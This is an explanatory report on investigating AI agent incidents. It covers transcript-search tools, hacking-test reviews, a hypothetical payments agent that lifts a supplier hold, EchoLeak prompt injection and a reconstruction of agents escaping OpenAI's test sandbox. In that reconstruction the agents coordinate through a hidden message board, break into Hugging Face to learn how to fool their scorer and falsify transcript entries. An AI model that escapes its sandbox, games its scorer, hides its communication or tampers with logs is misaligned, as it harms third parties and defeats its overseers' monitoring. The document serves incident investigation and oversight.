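Some researchers object that if models read the transcripts, someone still has to check the models. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a text is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and still be useful for reading transcripts. That seems right for a specific question, such as whether an agent changed a hold, but the false alarms in their own test show that the model's findings still need checking.

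### Docent and Inspect Scout

Several tools now automate the routine parts of a search. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, applies a written rubric to a collection of transcripts, and Kirgis and colleagues used it for their τ-bench study. Inspect Scout, an open-source library from Meridian Labs, lets researchers filter transcripts by details such as the model or task, then run keyword searches or have a language model read them. It prompts the model to explain its answer with references to particular messages, and prompts it again if the answer is in the wrong format. It can also compare the model's labels with those of human reviewers. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, makes a similar tool.

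Both papers that recommend these tools have co-authors from organisations that make them, so neither is an independent comparison. Users of the tools still have to make the difficult choices, such as what to look for and which errors to accept.

Dubois and colleagues describe some problems that careful instructions can reduce. Their reading model sometimes began working on the hacking task in a transcript instead of assessing the transcript, so they marked its beginning and end more clearly. They also suggest an "other" category so that the model can report anything that doesn't fit the rubric. Anyone who changes the model has to validate the whole setup again, because different models can interpret the same rubric differently.

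### Locating the faulty step

Once a search has found a bad run, the reviewer wants to know where it went wrong. Dubois and colleagues suggest asking a model for the "critical juncture", the point where the agent departed from a known correct solution. The payments company often won't have a correct solution to compare with.

The answer also depends on what counts as the fault. In the Harrow run, a reader looking for the first unauthorised action should answer step 18, while one looking for the last chance to avoid the loss might answer step 19, because the agent could have restored the hold instead of paying. People who label runs to test the reader have to agree on a definition first, or they will count reasonable answers as mistakes.

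It helps to report both exact and approximate accuracy. In an invented test on 100 failed runs of 80 steps each, a model names the exact step where the fault occurred in 25 runs and comes within five steps in 60. Random guessing would find the exact step in about one run in 80, so the model does much better than chance, but automatically blaming the step it named would be wrong in three runs out of four. A person who read the named step and the five steps on either side would find the fault in 60 of the runs, reading at most 11 steps per run instead of 80.

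Long runs may be especially difficult to review because language models can overlook details in the middle of long texts. Dubois and colleagues list the effect of transcript length on accuracy as an open question and suggest splitting long transcripts into smaller parts. Splitting could hide a fault that only shows across several steps, such as lifting a hold and later restoring it, so the parts should overlap or include a summary of what happened earlier. Even when a model identifies the correct step, reviewers need further evidence to show that the step caused the harm.

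### Anthropic's review of its hacking tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour, though nobody had reported any. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the results.

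Anthropic limited the search to 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It began on 23 July, found worrying transcripts that day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified six runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

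Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, even rarer than in the invented example. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them, and reading every run at 20 minutes each would have taken 47,000 hours. Automated search was the only practical way to get an answer within days.

However, the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic came across the missed transcripts in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

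The search missed the transcripts because they weren't in the set it covered, so a better reading model wouldn't have helped. Planting known cases in the 141,006 runs wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Anthropic could have found the missing set by comparing the searched runs with an independent list of all its tests, or with network logs showing which test machines had contacted the internet.

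Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no cases beyond the four, according to Infosecurity Magazine. SecurityWeek reports only that it found no further cases of comparable or greater severity, so there may have been less severe ones. In a set that large, wrongly flagging 1 transcript in 10,000 would produce about 48,000 false alarms. How reassuring the result is therefore depends on how Anthropic filtered its flags and how many known cases the search could find.

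### The UK review of 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a much smaller review that started with an alert. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a machine that was running a hacking test. The staff in charge of the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading.

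They found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test's scope, in 10 of the runs. Some were attempts to deceive real people or to get harmful code accepted into public software. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute hasn't found any resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs.

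With 8% of the runs affected, even a random sample of 20 would have had about an 85% chance of including an affected run. The institute was also able to have experts examine the full set, so it avoided the sampling problem that Anthropic faced. But the actions had begun on 25 July, and nobody was looking until general security monitoring raised an alert. The institute acknowledges that a monitor designed to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

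The counts are weak evidence of how often these models would behave this way in other settings. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and the report also describes agents finding and using accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The runs therefore weren't independent, and the difference between the two models is less certain than it appears from the counts. The institute had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules.

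The count also depends on what the reviewers decided was outside the test's scope, because the agents had no specific instruction against deceiving people or using the internet in these ways. Few people would dispute the most serious cases, but another team might have counted the minor ones differently. The institute is now searching its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed, and will need a definition of out-of-scope behaviour that different reviewers can apply in the same way.

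## Investigating an incident from the records

A search or an alert can identify a harmful run, but someone still has to work out why it happened. The hypothetical company's investigation begins on 30 September, when the accounts team discovers that Harrow's disputed £9,600 bill has been paid. The investigator first preserves the records and software versions, then decides what to examine and builds a timeline from independent sources. She lists rival explanations, looks for evidence that distinguishes between them, and tests those that remain by re-running the agent. Her report states how confident she is in each finding. All details of the investigation are invented.

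### Preserving the evidence

The payment is 16 days old. If the model's provider deletes transcripts after 30 days, the investigator has two weeks to ask for the provider's copy. She suspends automatic deletion of the company's own logs, copies them to storage that the agent can't reach, and records their hashes. She also saves the agent's instructions, settings and tools, and asks how long the provider will keep the exact model version available. A later version may behave differently, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure programmes that let investigators of severe incidents use the original.

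If harm is continuing, she has to stop it first, but repairs can destroy evidence. Restoring the supplier database from a backup, for example, could erase the history of changes to the hold, so she copies the database before anyone repairs it.

The investigator also shouldn't rely on the agent to collect evidence about itself. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and some of these agents tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. In October, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as they protect security systems.

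### Setting the scope and building a timeline

If the investigator examined only the Harrow run, she wouldn't learn whether the agent had lifted other holds. Reading every run would take too long, so she decides to examine each run in which the agent changed a hold since its instructions were last changed. She also writes down what she has left out, such as payments by other software on other days, so that nobody assumes she checked it.

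Her timeline takes each event from the system that carried it out, where possible, and not from the agent's description.

| Time on 14 September | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:41:50 | Agent lifts the hold | Supplier database |
| 10:42:05 | Agent asks to pay £4,180 | Harness |
| 10:42:50 | Clerk approves | Approval system |
| 10:42:52 | Bank confirms the payment | Bank |
| 10:43:10 | Other software pays the disputed £9,600 | Bank |
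| 10:43:40 | Agent restores the hold | Supplier database |

The hold was off for 1 minute 50 seconds, and the payment software paid the disputed bill during that time. This suggests that lifting the hold let the payment through. The software might instead have a fault that makes it ignore holds, but its log is evidence against this. On each of the four previous working days, the software tried to pay the same bill and stopped because of the hold.

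### Three kinds of cause

Once investigators know that the agent lifted the hold, they still have to find out why. They can use the three kinds of cause in the framework by Ezell and colleagues to identify possible explanations.

System factors are problems in how developers built the agent, and they stay the same from one use to the next. They can lie in the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the standing instructions (or system prompt), or the code around the model. Contextual factors are problems specific to a particular use: an unclear or conflicting task, a tool that fails or gives the agent too much access, or information that is missing, false or malicious.

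Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes. System and contextual factors make them more likely. Ezell and colleagues divide these errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. They use these terms to describe flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks as a person does.

For the Harrow run, an observation error would mean the agent overlooked the hold. An understanding error might mean it saw the hold but thought it was left over from a settled dispute. A decision error would mean it understood the hold but gave the due date priority. An execution error would mean it chose a sound plan but carried it out badly, for instance by editing the wrong supplier's record.

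The agent hadn't overlooked the hold, since the hold appears in its reasoning text. It made the edit it had planned, so an execution error is also unlikely. But the reason for the hold doesn't appear in the text, so the investigator can't yet tell whether the agent misunderstood the hold or understood it and made the wrong decision.

Some factors fit more than one category. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a reward function, which is part of how developers train a system but also expresses the goal of a task. They advise putting such a factor wherever it best helps people find a fix. This is sensible for one investigation, but it could make statistics misleading if two companies classify the same fault differently.

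### What remains unknown about EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required no action from the user. Microsoft fixed the problem after security researchers reported it. Public accounts of the attack don't fully explain any of the three kinds of cause.

| Kind of cause | Known | Unknown | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Copilot's filters stopped neither the instructions nor the leak | How the filters worked and why they failed | Filter documentation and change logs |
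| Context | An attacker could put instructions in an inbox that Copilot could read | Which wordings would work | The emails and the prompts built from them |
| Cognitive error | Copilot complied | Whether it mistook the instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway | Reasoning text and outputs |

The right fix depends on the answer to the last question. If Copilot failed to distinguish the user's instructions from those in outside text, marking outside text more clearly might help. If it identified the instructions as malicious but followed them anyway, clearer marking would probably do little, and Microsoft would need to change the model's training or block the leak in other software. Outsiders also can't judge the risk remaining after the fix without knowing what Microsoft changed.

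### Tracing malicious content through an application's code

Even a transcript may not show how malicious content got in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on GPT-Researcher, an open-source application that writes research summaries. A user reports that a summary contains false information, and the analyst considers three explanations: the model made it up, someone manipulated a web page, or someone poisoned the application's collection of reference documents.

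The log records the user's question, the research plan, links to web pages and requests to the model. This is enough to rule out the first two explanations, which leaves the documents as the remaining explanation. But the collection may hold hundreds of files, and the log doesn't record the function calls that loaded them. The analyst therefore can't identify the compromise entry point, the call that first brought the malicious content into the application.

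Static taint analysis can help by tracing where data from each call could go, without running the code. In GPT-Researcher, it finds 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted content. Ruling out code that couldn't have led to the entries in the log leaves 1,518. The analyst would need hours to check these by hand, because function and variable names often don't reveal what a call does for the agent. For example, a call named `load` might read a web page or a stored document.

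Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that connects the steps in the log to the code. Developers label the functions that exchange information with outside sources or with the application's storage. These were only 2% to 9% of the functions in the applications tested. Origin then follows the flow of data to sort the other functions by role, such as recalling stored information, planning and acting, or assembling a prompt. The analyst can query where recalled information flows into a prompt and from there into an action. For the poisoned document, this query reduced the part of the data-flow graph the analyst had to consider by 70%. A second, more specific query led to the line of code that loaded the document.

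If the application logs that call's inputs, the analyst can tell the user which file to remove. If it doesn't, the developers know where to add a log entry.

Origin led to the correct entry point in all eight attacks that Cai and colleagues examined across five applications. Three existing analysis tools traced the connection between the entry point and the harm in only one of 24 attempts, even when they were given the true entry point and the place where the harm appeared.

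One of the eight attacks also shows why a timeline may have to start before the harmful run. An attacker sent a chat message to Quivr, a conversational assistant, which stored it in memory. The application later retrieved the message during another user's chat. The analyst traced the two runs separately and connected them through the database table they shared.

The evidence is still limited to a few cases that the tool's developers chose. Origin is also meant for applications whose code fixes the order of steps. It generally can't identify the entry point when a model chooses the tool at each step, as in the payments agent. Investigators of such agents depend more on detailed logs from the time of the incident.

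### Re-running with one factor changed

In August, the payments company updated the agent's standing instructions to version 14, which added the sentence "Pay every approved invoice by its due date." The investigator suspects that this sentence led the agent to lift the hold. She re-runs the task with the version 13 instructions in a copy of the payment system, and this time the agent leaves the hold in place.

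That single result proves little because the model's output varies between runs. Suppose the agent lifts the hold in 60% of runs with version 14. Even if the new sentence had no effect, the agent would leave the hold in place in 40% of runs with version 13. A single run with version 14 would also fail to reproduce the incident 40% of the time, so that failure wouldn't clear the agent.

She therefore runs each version 20 times, in random order, keeping everything else the same. The agent lifts the hold in 12 runs with version 14 and 4 runs with version 13. If the versions made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 2% of the time. With only five runs of each version, the same percentages would be 3 runs and 1 run, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

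The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The estimated difference is 40 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be from about 10 to 62.

These runs estimate how the agent tends to behave, whereas the company wants to know what caused one particular payment. The agent lifts the hold in 20% of runs even with the old instructions. If the new sentence never discourages the agent from lifting a hold, it accounts for about

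(60% − 20%) / 60% = 67%

of the cases in which the agent lifts one under version 14. The sentence therefore probably made the difference in the Harrow run, but there is about a one in three chance that the agent would have lifted the hold anyway.

Where the re-run starts also matters. To test something the agent read just before step 18, such as the wording of an invoice, the investigator can restart from there. To test the instructions, she has to start from the beginning. A restart at step 18 would keep 17 steps of reasoning written under version 14, and a plan the new sentence influenced at step 5 could still affect the runs meant to exclude that sentence.

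The extra sentence might also change the agent's behaviour just by making the instructions longer. To check this, the investigator can run a third group of runs in which an irrelevant sentence of similar length replaces the suspect one. She should decide in advance which factors to test and report all the results. If she tested 20 factors that had no effect and accepted any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, she would have about a 64% chance of at least one false finding.

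Rare behaviour is harder to study this way. If the agent lifts a hold in 1% of runs, 20 runs probably won't show it. The copy can also differ from the real system in ways that affect the agent, so failing to reproduce the incident is weaker evidence than reproducing it.

### More than one cause

The new sentence probably made the agent more likely to lift the hold, but it didn't cause the loss alone. The agent's permissions were unclear, the clerk's screen didn't show the hold, and the payment software, which had rejected the bill four times, paid it without checking why the hold was gone. Changing any of these might have prevented the loss.

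Aviation investigators look beyond the last mistake using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Shappell and Wiegmann published in 2000. It has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision, and the influence of the organisation. Ezell and colleagues draw on methods like this when they treat an agent's error as the last in a chain of causes that starts with the agent's design. But their framework has no category for the people who approve an agent's actions, so an investigator who used it alone could miss the clerk's screen. HFACS would lead her to examine the screen as a problem of supervision.

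Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects more fundamentally to explaining accidents as chains of events. In her systems approach, safety depends on controlling how people, software and equipment interact, so an accident can happen even when each part works as designed. Much the same happened with Harrow, when the clerk approved a valid invoice and the payment software paid a bill that had no hold on it. Leveson also objects to naming a single root cause, because investigators tend to stop when they find someone or something to blame, and leave the other conditions in place. Ezell and colleagues cite her work as a precedent for examining context, but they keep the idea of a chain.

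In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that the model had become excessively flattering. The company said several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together. If none of them was faulty alone, an investigator looking for a single faulty change would not have found the cause.

If a report lists every contributing factor, readers may not know what to fix first. The investigator can rank the factors by how much loss a fix would prevent and what it would cost. Here, she might start by making the payment software get a person's approval before it pays any bill whose hold has just been lifted. That would help whether an agent, an employee or an attacker had lifted it.

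In her report, she states how confident she is in each conclusion. She is nearly certain that the bill went out because the hold was off, since the bank, the supplier database and the payment software's log all support this. She is fairly confident that the new sentence made the agent more likely to lift holds, and less confident that it was decisive in this run. She also states that she doesn't know whether the agent misunderstood the hold or chose to override it, or why the model gives so much weight to due dates.

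### What outside investigators need

To find out why the model behaves as it does, the investigator would need information that only its developer has. METR has described the access that independent researchers would need to investigate serious incidents. According to The Decoder, they should be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the environments in which the agents acted
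- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

METR also suggests ablation tests, in which a developer removes part of the training data and checks whether the behaviour changes. This is like re-running the payments agent without the new sentence, but far more expensive, because each comparison requires further training.

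METR wants this access so that it can ask not only what happened but also whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had rewarded such behaviour. It would also check whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower investigation to publish basic facts sooner. By comparison, its investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, according to the extract from their report republished by beSpacific (2026).

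Anthropic has since gone further by giving six METR researchers access to its systems comparable to an employee's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

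This access is still voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that AI companies have considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that they propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel people to provide evidence.

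A legal power to demand records wouldn't be enough by itself. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical skill to analyse these incidents, and that the public may learn little if only a few people can see the evidence. Arnold and Llerena's proposal partly addresses the first concern by letting the new body work with outside experts such as METR.

### Turning findings into rules

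An investigation is most useful if it stops the same thing from happening again. The payments company could add to the agent's instructions that only the finance manager may lift a hold. If the agent then lifts no holds in 20 re-runs (an invented result), the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Enforcing the rule in software would be safer because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

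*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that responds to incidents and writes such rules automatically. People first describe in ordinary language which tool should trigger a check, what counts as an incident, and how to repair it. After the agent uses that tool, AIR has it check whether an incident has occurred. If so, the agent limits the harm, repairs what it can and stops the task. AIR then has it write a new rule that blocks similar plans in later runs. In one example, an agent copies a sensitive file to an unprotected folder, then deletes the copy and writes a rule that blocks plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

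Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with agents that wrote code, controlled a simulated household robot or used a web browser, all running on GPT-5. AIR detected more than 90% of the incidents for each kind of agent, and its new rules prevented most of them from happening again. Recognising an incident took about 7 to 12 seconds and responding took another 11 to 26. At that speed, AIR could have restored the hold on Harrow before the disputed bill went out.

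Xiao and colleagues wrote the original rules from the test's own risk categories, so these results show that AIR works on known kinds of incident. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection fell to 85% for the coding agent and 89% for the browser agent. Some of GPT-5's rules were too narrow, and others called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35, so those runs may not have tested AIR thoroughly. Harmless tasks took at least 40% longer with AIR. A company that uses automatic repair should save the state of the system before each repair, so that the repair doesn't erase evidence.

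*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that existing rules become outdated. The system starts with rules written by experts and a set of runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It looks for an exception to add when a rule flags a safe run, and for a way to broaden the rules when they miss an unsafe one. In one example, a rule flags every script that connects to the internet. The system adds an exception for tools that install software packages, then a new condition to catch scripts that read passwords and contact an outside computer.

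In tests on agents that run code, AutoSpec raised the rules' F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.70 to 0.98. For household robots, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.93. The robot result is too optimistic as a guide to performance on new runs, because the reported counts include all 52 unsafe robot runs in the data, so the system must have learned from at least some of the runs it was tested on. In a separate test on unseen tasks, the scores were 0.96 for code and 0.84 for robots, and a fifth of the alarms about robots were false.

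AutoSpec also depends on accurate labels. Ma and colleagues suggest taking these from people's decisions to approve or reject actions, but a clerk approved the payment to Harrow, so AutoSpec would have learned that the payment was safe. The company would have to correct the label after its investigation. AutoSpec is also limited to combining conditions that developers have given it. If none of those conditions tests whether the agent lifted a hold earlier in the run, AutoSpec can't write the rule the company needs.

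### Duties to report serious incidents

A company may also have to report an incident to the authorities, sometimes before it has finished investigating. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

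Article 73 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must report once they establish that the system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers can send an incomplete report first. They must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later analysis of the causes. The duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the delayed rules for those systems apply.

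Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, already have a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.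 An agent could therefore break into another company's systems without its developer having to report it under this law.

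## How the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was reconstructed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, and an internal research model could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of text. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but many found a way to leave messages for each other in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied their software packages, and some reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and code.

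Nobody at OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in until 20 July. Hugging Face, the victim, has published its own timeline, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes the results of an outside inquiry. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and joined the inquiry under contract to METR.

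### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI has since searched its records and dated the first note between agents to 12 May, when one agent asked others for a missing file. Its staff noticed something wrong three times before the break-in.

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | No response reported |
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run that used Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
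| 5 July | Agents with administrator-level control of Artifactory | Took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders correctly identified the test and the message board. Yet OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the incident response leaders weren't aware of the board or of why messages between agents mattered. The June findings apparently hadn't reached them. The July repairs therefore dealt with weaknesses in Artifactory, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board by a different method.

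More logging wouldn't have helped here, because OpenAI's staff already had the important facts. It is harder to judge whether the decision of 27 June was reasonable at the time. A company that tests hacking agents should expect some alarms about scanning, and OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alarms its staff handled that month. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

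### How two investigations met

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders traced these to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. They had not yet found evidence that Hugging Face was involved. The agents had been keeping files in an account on an outside storage service, and the responders preserved those files and removed them from public view. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and told the company.

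Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in. This alone was suggestive but not conclusive, because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where anyone could have taken them. But Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service. Hugging Face had gathered that evidence before anyone suspected OpenAI, so the match was hard to explain as a coincidence.

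Hugging Face's timeline also provides a check on when the attack ended. According to the timeline, the company cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found agents in the transcripts remarking around then that their credentials had stopped working. However, the inquiry relied on Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines for some technical details of the attack, so its agreement with them on those details isn't independent confirmation.

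### Choosing the transcripts

The three investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, because the first transcripts they received did not represent the whole incident well.

OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. This produced about 80 transcripts at first and about 285 by the end of the first visit. On the second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to identify their authors. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify who wrote only three of those. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed,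 the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts.

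The larger set changed Wijk and colleagues' understanding as well as their numbers. After two visits, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was, and they had mistaken the name of an important agent for a phase of a project. Once they could trace each message to its author, they could see which agent had given which instructions.

The messages came from OpenAI's 20 July copy of the board. It contained about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. After reassembling what they could, the investigators counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They believe that unclassified entries would bring the total above 70,000.

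### Rebuilding the times of actions

The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't recover the action times with the time and computing power available. Without them, it would have been difficult to tell which agent had an idea first and which ones copied it.

Wijk and colleagues looked for places where a tool had shown an agent the real time, such as the date in a web server's reply. They estimated when other actions happened from their positions between these known times. Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 of its transcript and 10:30 at entry 260. Entry 220 is a third of the way between them, so they would estimate its time as 10:10. This method assumes that every entry took equally long, so the estimate would be badly wrong if the agent had spent 25 minutes waiting for one program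 to finish.

The method was tested by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. These results slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and large errors are likely in the gaps between them.

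OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' times were right to within seconds for the 10 actions where a tool had shown the agent the time, and to within a few minutes for the 10 whose times they had estimated. With only 10 estimates checked, as many as a quarter of such estimates could still have larger errors, at the 95% confidence level.

The main events of the attack can also be compared with OpenAI's own list:

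| Event (times in UTC) | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finds working Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| Agents first run commands on its servers, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

The times in the two accounts agree well, but some details differ. Wijk and colleagues describe the first discovery as two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. The accounts also appear to disagree about when the new message board began. OpenAI gives 16:01 on 8 July for the first entry, and Wijk and colleagues give about 23:00 for the first message. But Wijk and colleagues also say that the agent behind that message had discovered seven hours earlier that it could write there, so OpenAI's time is probably that of the agent's first test, and the later time that of its first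 attempt to communicate.

### Tracing 100 messages

On the third visit, the investigators repeated their test of how much was missing. They drew another 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent search all the transcripts for the author of each one. For 93 of them, the agent found the action that produced the message. For six more, it found the author but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or had lost a segment. It couldn't find the author of the remaining message.

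From this, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the first share could plausibly be as low as 94.6%, and the second could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. A separate calculation, based on how many times the agents' software environments had reset, suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the activity, which is consistent with the tracing results.

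The test measures coverage of only the main message board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from the transcripts, and the test wouldn't detect this because the agent would have written none of the sampled messages. Agents also exchanged messages elsewhere. OpenAI told the investigators that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory. The investigators didn't check this estimate carefully, but their own searches suggested that little communication took place outside Artifactory.

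### How many agents took part, and why

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The first figure is more reliable because it comes largely from a search for the board's address, while the second depends on a language model's judgement of what each agent was doing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it, though some may have done so only briefly. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

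The agents' motive is less certain, and the two reports differ on it. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the secret texts without using the intended flaws, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for not using those flaws. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer.

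An AI analyst labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could give each agent several motives. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they note that the two leading motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer. The finding that agents wanted to know about the scorer is well supported, but their main motive is less certain. Still, it makes sense that agents that already had the answers would want something else.

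There is better evidence for what started the cheating. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. However, agents that worked for longer were also more likely to use the board, and hard tasks take longer. The figures don't separate the effect of a task being impossible from the effect of the extra time.

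Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search for agents that had considered warning a person returned 10 cases, of which only three to six were real, and none of those agents warned anyone.

### Missing records and closed questions

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Agents had also falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The known examples were small and obvious, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones.

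This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both claims could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it after agents had regained administrator access to Artifactory, which probably let them change or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that any such changes were important.

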